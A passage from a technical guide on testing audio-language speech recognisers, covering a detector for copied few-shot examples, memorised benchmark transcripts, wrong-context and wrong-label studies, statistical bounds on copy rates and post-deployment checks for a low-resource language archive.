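Models may also react to silence itself, which is a different input from no audio. *When Silence Matters* (2025) tests for this by adding silence, noise or everyday sounds to written questions that need no audio. Using an unrelated recording of normal speech avoids this problem, so it is a useful second test.

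Replacing the audio with silence or with unrelated recordings had similar effects on Mizar, a small audio-language model. Its accuracy on MMAU, a multiple-choice test about sounds, music and speech, fell by 8.2 percentage points with silence and 9.2 with unrelated recordings, according to *Mizar* (2026). Such drops can be small because many of the questions can be answered from their text alone. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025), five models averaged 49.8% on a version of MMAU with silent audio, compared with 25.5% for guessing. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* reports that eight models kept 60% to 72% of their full accuracy across three tests without any audio.

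If the speech is removed from a transcription prompt, a model should get almost nothing right unless the sentence is in its examples or its training data. A tester can also remove the speech gradually, as *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) does by masking growing shares of a recording, up to complete silence. In a few-shot prompt, this method could show how much speech has to be masked before the model starts copying an example.

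### A copy detector

Software can flag likely copies by comparing three texts: the output o, the correct transcript t and an example transcript c. The edit distance d(x, y) is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn x into y. Edit similarity converts this distance into a score:

s(x, y) = 1 − d(x, y) / number of words in the longer text

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts that share no words. The detector finds the example c that is most similar to the output, and flags the output only if both of these hold:

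s(o, c) ≥ 0.8

s(o, c) − s(t, c) ≥ 0.3

A recording is flagged only if the output is very similar to the example, and much more similar to it than the correct transcript is. The copy rate is the share of recordings flagged. The cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.3 are illustrative, and a tester should set the actual values before looking at any results.

Suppose again that the speaker says "the boat left at dawn". The table shows what the detector would do with four outputs.

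| Output | Closest example | s(o, c) | s(t, c) | Difference | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my boat sells fish every Friday | my sister sells fish every Friday | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | Yes |
| he never told us his name | my sister sells fish every Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| the boat left at dawn | the boat left at noon | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| the boat left at noon | the boat left at noon | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |

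The output "my boat sells fish every Friday" differs from the example in one of six words, so its similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. The correct transcript shares no words with that example, so the whole 0.83 counts as evidence of copying. The invented sentence "he never told us his name" shares no words with any example, so the detector doesn't flag it.

Copying is harder to detect when the prompt example resembles the correct transcript. A retrieval method such as TICL might supply the example "the boat left at noon" for a recording of "the boat left at dawn". A detector that used only s(o, c) would flag a perfect transcript, because it shares four of its five words with the example. Subtracting s(t, c) prevents this false alarm.

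The subtraction also makes the detector miss some real copies. If the model copies "the boat left at noon", the difference is only 0.20. The difference is at most 1 − s(t, c), so with these cutoffs the detector cannot flag any output when the closest example is more than 70% similar to the correct transcript.

Short sentences can still cause false alarms. Suppose the speaker says "come in now", an example reads "come in" and the model writes "come in". The output matches the example perfectly and the correct transcript has a similarity of 0.67 to it, so the detector flags a copy. But the model may have just missed the last word. A tester can prevent these false alarms by also requiring the output to contain at least one word that is in the example but that the speaker did not say.

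A copy rate is easiest to interpret when the examples share little wording with the target. Retrieved examples may produce a different rate, so they are worth testing too if you plan to use them. Swapping the examples or planting marker words can expose copies that the detector misses.

To catch joined examples, the detector should also compare each example with every stretch of output as long as that example. For languages written without spaces between words, it should count characters instead of words. Unrelated sentences share many characters, so this version needs its own cutoffs.

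Outputs can also match prompt examples by chance. To estimate how often, a tester can run the detector on the same outputs but compare them with an equal number of transcripts from the same collection that were not in the prompt. The model cannot have copied these from the prompt, so the match rate estimates how often the detector flags outputs when there is no copying.

### Benchmark transcripts learned in training

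A model can also write words it learned in training instead of what the speaker said. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI (2026) tested 11 open speech recognisers, seven of which use a large language model as decoder. They looked for cases where models reproduce the reference transcripts of benchmarks (the texts counted as correct in these public tests) even when the audio contradicts them.

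The researchers mainly used English speeches from VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings whose reference transcripts contain many errors. The transcripts often leave out a clearly audible opening "Thank you, Mr President", for example. To find these errors, they ran four recognisers and kept the places where all four differed from the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 errors in 745 clips. In a subset that people had corrected by hand, 93% of the errors found this way were also among the human corrections.

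Six models reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors, and the other five reproduced at most 9%. The same six had the lowest word error rates on the benchmark, at 5.4% to 5.8%. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the human corrections, but the reproduction rates were higher, at 52% for Cohere Transcribe, 38% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 8% for Whisper.

The researchers then changed the sound around the disputed words. The table gives the percentage of reference errors that some of the models reproduced.

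| Model | Full clip | Disputed words and their neighbours only | Full clip followed by eight seconds of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The models at the top of the table could often transcribe the disputed words correctly in isolation. Something else in the recording, such as the voice or the room's acoustics, led them to write the benchmark's version. Adding unrelated conversation removed most of this effect in all of them except Granite Speech.

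In another test, the researchers silenced every mention of a number in a clip and checked whether the model still wrote it. Of 62 numbers that were hard to predict from the surrounding words, Cohere Transcribe wrote 36% correctly and Phi-4-Multimodal wrote 11% correctly.

Lebryk and colleagues also measured audio lift, which is the audio gain per character, measured against a silent clip instead of no clip. For the silenced numbers, Cohere Transcribe had a lift of 1.52 with the original recordings and 0.54 when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. Both lifts were positive even though the audio had no sound from which to decode the numbers. A positive audio gain therefore does not by itself show that a model decoded a word, because other features of the recording can make text it learned in training more likely.

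A model may end its answer when given silence, which can also distort measurements of audio gain. With silent input and no standard instruction, the recogniser Moonshine gave the end-of-answer token a probability of 76%. The researchers therefore excluded this token from the scores both with and without speech.

To test whether the models had memorized particular recordings, the researchers collected new Parliament speeches from June 2026, after all the models had been trained. Cohere Transcribe reproduced only 12% of the reference errors in these speeches, but Phi-4-Multimodal still reproduced 19%. The new reference transcripts contain the same kinds of error as the old ones, including missing courtesies, so Phi-4-Multimodal may have learned to leave out such phrases in general.

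None of these prompts contained examples, so the study did not observe example copying. As with stock phrases, text learned in training should usually stay the same when the examples are swapped, and a planted marker can appear only if the model copies it. Removing the speech is less useful for distinguishing copied examples from text learned in training, because a model might output either when there is no speech.

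A model may also write the right sentence partly from memory if the target recordings come from a public benchmark whose text it saw in training. The tester would then credit it with using the audio. New, unpublished recordings avoid this problem.

### Wrong context and unrelated text

If changing the prompt raises the error rate, the model may have copied the new text, but extra text can also make a model refuse, ramble or stop early.

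*IndicContextEval* compares seven prompts with different context, using 56 hours of natural speech from 555 speakers of eight Indian languages. One prompt has no context and another names only the language. The other five name the language and add one item each. The lists of terms contain 20 to 30 words from the speaker's professional field, which may or may not occur in the recording. The adversarial prompt instead uses terms from an unrelated field, such as medical terms for a talk on robotics. The table gives word error rates.

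| Context in the prompt | GPT-4o Transcribe | Gemini 3 Flash | Sarvam Audio | Gemma 3n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 24.3% | 20.4% | 51.2% |
| Language only | 28.6% | 18.9% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Speaking style, region and field | 28.4% | 19.3% | 16.8% | 52.2% |
| Short description of the recording | 26.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 40.2% |
| Relevant terms in English | 28.0% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 46.4% |
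| Relevant terms in the language's own script | 26.0% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Wrong terms in the language's own script | 28.5% | 19.7% | 16.7% | 48.0% |

The wrong terms raised Gemma 3n's error rate by 9.2 points compared with naming only the language, and the paper concludes that the model relies blindly on the list. Much of this increase may have another cause, because relevant terms also raised the error rate, by 4.4 points, and accurate details about the recording raised it by 13.5. With relevant terms in the right script, 13.2% of Gemma 3n's outputs contained severe hallucinations or repetitions. With the wrong list, its error rate on specialist terms rose by less than one point.

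Comparing the last two rows is fairer, because both prompts include lists of the same kind and similar length. With wrong terms instead of relevant ones, Gemma 3n did 4.8 points worse, GPT-4o Transcribe 2.4, Gemini 3 Flash 2.2 and Sarvam Audio 1.0. These differences combine the benefit of relevant terms with any harm from wrong ones. Measuring copying would also require counting how often a wrong term appeared in a transcript.

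A tester needs to try both helpful and wrong context, because a model that does no worse with wrong context may be checking the text against the audio or may be making little use of any context. In the same test, GPT-4o Transcribe and Sarvam Audio both did no worse with wrong terms than with the language-only prompt. But relevant terms lowered GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate on specialist vocabulary by 11.7 points and Sarvam Audio's by only 4.2.

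*When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) added controls for the amount and type of text. Dysarthria is a motor disorder that can make speech slurred, slow or irregular. The researchers gave ten models 11,218 English recordings of people with the disorder. Some prompts included the speaker's diagnosis and clinical ratings of features such as unclear consonants. This information had little effect on some models and made others worse.

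For two models, the researchers replaced the profile with a wrong profile, random text or filler of the same length. The wrong profile came from a speaker with a different diagnosis, the random text was unrelated to the task, and the filler repeated instructions about transcription. The table gives word error rates, with each clip's rate capped at 100%.

| Text in the prompt | Voxtral-Small | Gemma 4 E2B |
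|---|---|---|
| Short request to transcribe | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| Correct clinical profile | 18.9% | 37.2% |
| Wrong clinical profile | 19.0% | 38.3% |
| Random text | 17.0% | 36.1% |
| Filler instructions | 15.3% | 30.2% |

Correct and wrong profiles did almost equal harm, so the details of the profile hardly mattered. Random text caused most of the same increase. Moure and colleagues conclude that prompt length was not the cause, because filler instructions did much less harm. That conclusion holds for Gemma 4 E2B, but in Voxtral-Small the filler accounted for 1.4 points of the 5.0-point increase, so length may have contributed there.

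Some models repeated words in loops, as if imitating the speech problems in the profile, and others paraphrased the speaker. Gemma 4 12B refused about 24% of requests with clinical prompts, up from 2.4%, often because it mistook a spoken command for an instruction to itself. Loops, paraphrases and refusals all raise the error rate without the model copying a transcript. A few-shot test could separate them from copying by replacing the examples with random text of the same length and running the copy detector on the outputs from both versions of the prompt.

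Resistance to wrong text can be misleading after training, too. When Moure and colleagues fine-tuned Voxtral-Small on prompts with and without clinical details, the profile no longer did harm. But the model's scores with correct and wrong profiles were within half a percentage point of each other, so it had learned to tolerate the text without making much use of its content.

### Wrong labels that a model could check

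Developers also use audio-language models as judges that rate or compare recordings. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six such judges would repeat a wrong label from the prompt. One task was to name which of eight emotions an actor expressed while reading a neutral sentence. Another was to identify whether speech was in English, French, German or Japanese.

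The researchers supplied a wrong label with each recording and measured the follow rate, the share of answers that repeated it. With K possible labels, they set the chance rate at 1/(K − 1), which is 14% for emotions and 33% for languages. They then corrected for chance:

corrected rate = (follow rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The correction for chance counts negative values as zero. It lowers a follow rate of 85% for emotions to 82%, and a rate of 27% for languages to zero. It matters less for transcription, because a model is unlikely to produce a long example sentence by chance.

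Park and colleagues tried the wrong label in four places in the prompt. For each judge, the table gives accuracy from audio alone and the uncorrected follow rate at the place where that judge followed the label most.

| Judge | Emotion, accuracy from audio | Emotion, wrong label followed | Language, accuracy from audio | Language, wrong label followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
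| GPT-Audio | 29% | 99% | 99% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 97% | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 57% | 36% | 33% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 41% | 99% | 89% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 25% | 3% | 11% |

Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct often repeated wrong emotion labels but rarely repeated wrong language labels. They identified emotions poorly from audio and languages almost perfectly. The language results for Voxtral-Small are weak evidence, because only 10% of its answers in this test contained a valid label.

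By analogy, a model should be most likely to copy an example when it cannot decode the target audio well enough to rule the example out. Audio Flamingo 3 is an exception. It identified 99% of the languages from audio alone, yet it followed 89% of the wrong labels when they appeared as a hint in the grading instructions. When the same labels came before the question, it followed only 7%. A model that can decode speech may therefore still copy, and test results from one prompt layout may not apply to another.

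Park and colleagues also put wrong labels in a written description of each recording. Four judges still identified the language almost perfectly when given both the description and the audio, which the researchers attribute to the audio. But the description included a transcript, and most of the judges could identify the language from it without the audio, so this part of the audit cannot show that the audio corrected the label.

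In another test, the judges compared two recordings in both orders. When the recordings were joined into one file, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time, whichever recording was there. Reordering the examples in a few-shot prompt would show whether a model tends to copy a particular sentence or whichever example is in a particular position.

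## Deciding whether a model can be trusted with a language

Suppose an archive wants to transcribe 10,000 recordings in a low-resource language with a few-shot prompt. It has 300 ten-second clips with correct transcripts, ten from each of 30 speakers. The archive has to use these 50 minutes of speech to supply the prompt's examples, choose between prompts and test whether the model copies the examples. The archive's pass marks are only suggestions, because there appears to be no accepted standard for copy rates.

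### Dividing the clips

The archive first divides the clips by speaker.

| Clips | Speakers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | Examples for the prompt |
| 60 | 6 | Trial clips, for choosing the prompt and the copy detector's cutoffs |
| 200 | 20 | Final test clips, for a single run at the end |

The archive chooses its prompt using trial clips that are separate from the final test clips. Otherwise, it would favour a prompt that happened to suit the test clips, and the result would look too good. It also removes any prompt example whose wording closely resembles a trial or test sentence, so that a copied example can't pass as a correct transcript.

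Testing a model on speakers who are absent from its training data shows how it handles new voices. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a collection of African speech, keeps all its test speakers out of the training data for this reason. With few speakers, however, the result depends heavily on who is in the test. In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022) trained recognisers repeatedly, holding out a different speaker each time. The word error rate varied by 13 points between speakers in Iban and by 55 points in Fongbe. For one endangered language, the recordings came from only one speaker, and the rate still varied by more than 25 points between recording sessions.

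Liu and colleagues recommend testing on several divisions of the data. The archive can do this by changing which speakers in its trial clips supply the prompt examples. An archive with only one speaker can separate clips by session and text instead.

### The order of the tests

The archive begins with the test that could make the others unnecessary.

| Step | Clips | What the archive does | Result that stops the process |
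|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 trial clips | Compares the few-shot prompt with a zero-shot prompt and a dedicated recogniser | The few-shot prompt is no more accurate than the better alternative |
| 2 | 60 trial clips | Runs the copy detector and has a speaker of the language read every output | Copies remain after three revisions of the prompt |
| 3 | 20 trial clips | Changes the audio and the examples, and plants a marker word | The marker appears, or the output follows the examples when they change |
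| 4 | 200 final test clips | Runs the chosen prompt once | Two or more copies, or no gain over the better alternative |

A model can't copy prompt examples if it is given a zero-shot prompt or is a plain CTC recogniser, because it receives no examples. If either option is as accurate as few-shot prompting, the archive can use it and skip the tests for copying.

A model that takes examples isn't always more accurate than a good recogniser that doesn't. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Omnilingual ASR on spontaneous speech from the WAXAL collection. The table gives word error rates for seven languages. The two 7B models each have about seven billion parameters, and only one takes examples.

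| Language | 7B model without examples | 7B model with ten examples | Smaller model fine-tuned on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 21.8% | 26.9% | 11.7% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 36.0% | 29.7% |
| Ewe | 49.5% | 53.7% | 28.7% |
| Fula | 52.7% | 51.2% | 38.6% |
| Acholi | 60.7% | 46.4% | 33.0% |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 64.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 72.4% | 35.8% |

The model with examples did better in three languages and worse in four. Fine-tuning did best in every language, but it used at least 25 hours of speech for each, which the archive doesn't have.

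*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) recommends dedicated recognisers for legal and medical records where they support the language, partly because general models often paraphrase. But Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, had a lower WER than Omnilingual's dedicated CTC recogniser in 11 of 20 languages. Sahara v2, another dedicated recogniser, beat Gemini in 15 of the 19 languages with results for both, but its developer, Intron, employs some of the researchers. The archive therefore has to compare the two kinds of model on its own recordings.

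### The 3/n bound

Suppose the model copies in none of n test clips. If its true copy rate is p and the clips are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher copy rate would produce at least one copy in more than 95% of such tests. The table gives the bound for tests with zero, one or two copies.

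| Independent clips | No copies | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Even after finding no copies in 200 clips, the archive can't rule out a copy rate of 1.5%, which would mean 150 false transcripts among its 10,000 recordings.

The bound is too low if the clips are not independent. A model may copy whenever it fails to decode a particular voice, in which case ten clips from one speaker tell the archive little more than one clip would. The same applies if several people read the same text. A common approximation for the effective number of clips is

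n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of clips per speaker and ρ measures how alike one speaker's clips are, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. With ten clips per speaker and ρ = 0.1, the archive's 200 clips count as about 105, and the bound rises from 1.5% to 2.8%. If ρ = 1, they count as only 20, and the bound is 14%. A test without copies gives no information about ρ, so the archive should report the number of speakers and texts beside the number of clips.

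The results can also depend on which examples are in the prompt. If every test prompt contains the same five transcripts, the test shows little about how the model behaves with other examples. The archive could make ten sets of examples and use each set for 20 test clips.

For differences in error rate, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) recommends resampling blocks of related clips instead of single clips. The archive would draw speakers at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the difference between two systems, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the difference. If it's unclear which clips belong together, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes how to infer the blocks from the data. If a test finds no copies, the archive still needs the 3/n bound, because every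 resample would also have a copy rate of zero.

### How reports can hide copying

Researchers often cap each clip's WER at 100%, as the MetaSICL and FSA-GRPO studies did. Suppose a model has a WER of 20% on 90 clips, but on ten others it outputs several prompt examples joined together, for a WER of 600% on each. If every clip counts equally, its average WER is 78% without the cap and 28% with it. A model that never copies but makes moderate errors on every clip could also average 28%.

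Even without a cap, an average can hide occasional copies. If 5% of outputs are copies with a WER of 120% and the rest have a WER of 20%, the average is 25%, only five points higher than it would be without the copies. A report should give the copy rate separately, along with the share of clips with a WER above 100%.

Olufemi and colleagues show how counting failures separately from word error rate (WER) helps. One of their fine-tuned Whisper models wrote long passages of English for 124 of 638 Luganda recordings. They left its WER out of the main results because they considered it not meaningful, but reported the number of failures. That number rose to 192 after shorter training, so they ruled out overfitting as the cause.

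Averages across languages can hide a complete failure in one of them. The table shows word error rates from Awobade and colleagues for languages they counted as supported.

| Language | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T v2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, African accents | 9% | 16% | 7% |
| Afrikaans | 45% | 18% | 16% |
| Swahili | 63% | 16% | 16% |
| Yoruba | 94% | 37% | 27% |
| Shona | 110% | 76% | 71% |
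| Amharic | 166% | 44% | 58% |
| Sesotho | No result | No result | 161% |

Gemini's word error rate (WER) in Sesotho is 161%, which can't be inferred from its 47% average over all 20 languages. An older model, Whisper medium, had a WER of 447% in Amharic, which its documentation also lists as supported.

"Supported" can mean several things. For Whisper, the researchers counted the languages on the developer's list. For general models such as Gemini, they also counted languages in which the model could chat fluently in writing, which shows little about how well it transcribes speech. A model may also transcribe one kind of speech in a language much better than another. SeamlessM4T's WER for Amharic was 44% in AfriVox but 99% on the spontaneous speech in WaxalNet, though the two studies prepared the text differently before scoring.

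### What native speakers found in 19 languages

For WaxalNet, native speakers of all 19 languages also reviewed transcripts from three small fine-tuned models (two versions of Whisper and a CTC recogniser). For each language and model, they compared 40 outputs with the recordings and the correct transcripts. Half came from the quarter of outputs with the lowest error rates and half from the quarter with the highest.

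The reviewers found unbounded repetition loops in 14 of the 19 languages. In one Soga recording, Whisper transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than 100 times. In an automatic count over the full test sets, however, loops appeared in only 1.2% of outputs from the smaller Whisper model and 0.6% from the larger one.

The two results are compatible, because the reviewers deliberately read bad outputs. If 1.2% of the outputs in each language contained a loop, and all of these were in the worst quarter, a reviewer who read 20 outputs from that quarter would find a loop in about 63% of languages. A reviewer who read 40 random outputs would find one in 38%. The archive's reader should therefore look at the worst outputs as well as a random sample.

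Reviewers also noticed that WER overstates how much some errors matter. When the CTC recogniser wrote the Acholi word "kacato" as "ka cato", this counted as two errors, but a reader can easily recover the word. A fluent sentence copied from the prompt doesn't help the reader work out what the speaker said.

The reviewers' explanations were less reliable than their observations. They suggested that special letters and accents contributed to errors, but the share of such letters did not predict the error rate across the 17 languages in Latin script. The reviewers were volunteers without linguistic training, and the study did not measure how often they agreed. None of the models they reviewed was given examples in its prompt, so the review could not have found example copying.

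### Documented harm from invented transcripts

The best-documented cases of harm come from AI scribes, which listen to a conversation and write notes or letters about it. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and a patient was wrongly told they had nerve damage. Another wrote that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that a patient found an invented claim of drug use in a medical letter.

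Similar errors occur in social work. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 17 UK local authorities, where social workers had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts. One of them told Social Work Today that the client had never talked about suicide. In that case, the tool was writing a summary, not a word-for-word transcript.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a speech recogniser invents text in *Careless Whisper*. They ran Whisper on 13,140 short clips from English interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. They confirmed invented passages in 187 transcripts, or 1.4%, and judged that 38% of the inventions could cause harm, for instance because they described violence or a false health condition. The study did not show that any harm followed.

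None of these cases is known to involve example copying. The errors in the Whisper study can't have come from it, because the requests contained no examples. The accounts of AI scribes don't attribute any error to copying, and many of those errors arose in summaries, where a tool can also omit or misinterpret what was said.

In the reported medical and social work cases, someone who knew the facts could spot the error. An archive may have no one who can do this, because the speaker may have died and the people searching the transcripts may not know the language.

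### Checks after deployment

Once the archive starts transcribing new recordings, it has no correct transcripts to check against, but it can still compare every output with the examples in the prompt. If an output closely matches an example, the archive runs the recording again with different examples and keeps the transcript only if it stays the same.

Koenecke and colleagues detected invented passages partly by transcribing the same recording twice, since these passages usually differed between runs. This may not work for detecting copied examples. With greedy decoding and an unchanged prompt, the model would normally produce the same copy again, so the prompt examples also have to change between runs.

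Output length provides another check. Olufemi and colleagues discarded reference transcripts that required more than four words per second, because most were cut short or misaligned. The archive could apply a similar limit to outputs, allowing at most 40 words for a ten-second clip. This would catch many loops and joined examples, but a single copied sentence would pass.

A speaker of the language should also check a random sample, perhaps 20 transcripts a month. If they find no copies, the 95% upper bound on the copying rate is about 14% after one month and 1% after 15 months. The count has to start again whenever the archive changes the prompt or the developer updates the model.

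The software should return an empty transcript if the recording contains no speech, if the output changes when the prompt examples change, or if the output is too long for the recording. An empty transcript scores no better than many copied sentences, but staff can see from it that someone still needs to listen. The archive should report how many transcripts it withheld, because a system can lower its error rate by skipping difficult recordings.

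### Strict testing when transcripts are scarce

Transcripts are expensive even for large projects. For WAXAL, paid local experts transcribed only 10% to 17% of the audio, leaving about 11,760 hours untranscribed. When Diack and colleagues had a second person check part of the work, the two versions differed by 4.8% of characters on average. An archive that required a model's character error rate to be lower than this could be asking for more agreement than two people achieve.

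Testing also uses clips that could improve a model. In the study of Archi, 45 minutes of speech were enough to make a recogniser much better at identifying the language's sounds, and the archive's 300 clips contain only slightly more. After the final test, the archive can fine-tune a model on all its clips, but it will need new ones to test the result.

A pass mark that allows no copies can reject a useful model by chance. A model that copies in 0.5% of independent clips has only a 37% chance of producing no copies in 200 clips. If the archive allows one copy, that model's chance of passing rises to 74%, while the upper bound on the copying rate after a pass rises from 1.5% to at most 2.3%. The procedure therefore stops at two copies instead of one.

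A community with only 30 test clips can't show that the copy rate is below about 10%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for drafts that a speaker will correct while listening to the recording, but not for transcripts that people will search or quote without checking the audio, since up to a tenth of them could contain another person's words.

Drafts are useful only if correcting them saves time. The social workers in Parker's account spent from a few minutes to hours checking the output. Before using scarce clips for further tests, a community could have a speaker correct ten drafts and transcribe ten similar recordings from scratch, then compare the times.
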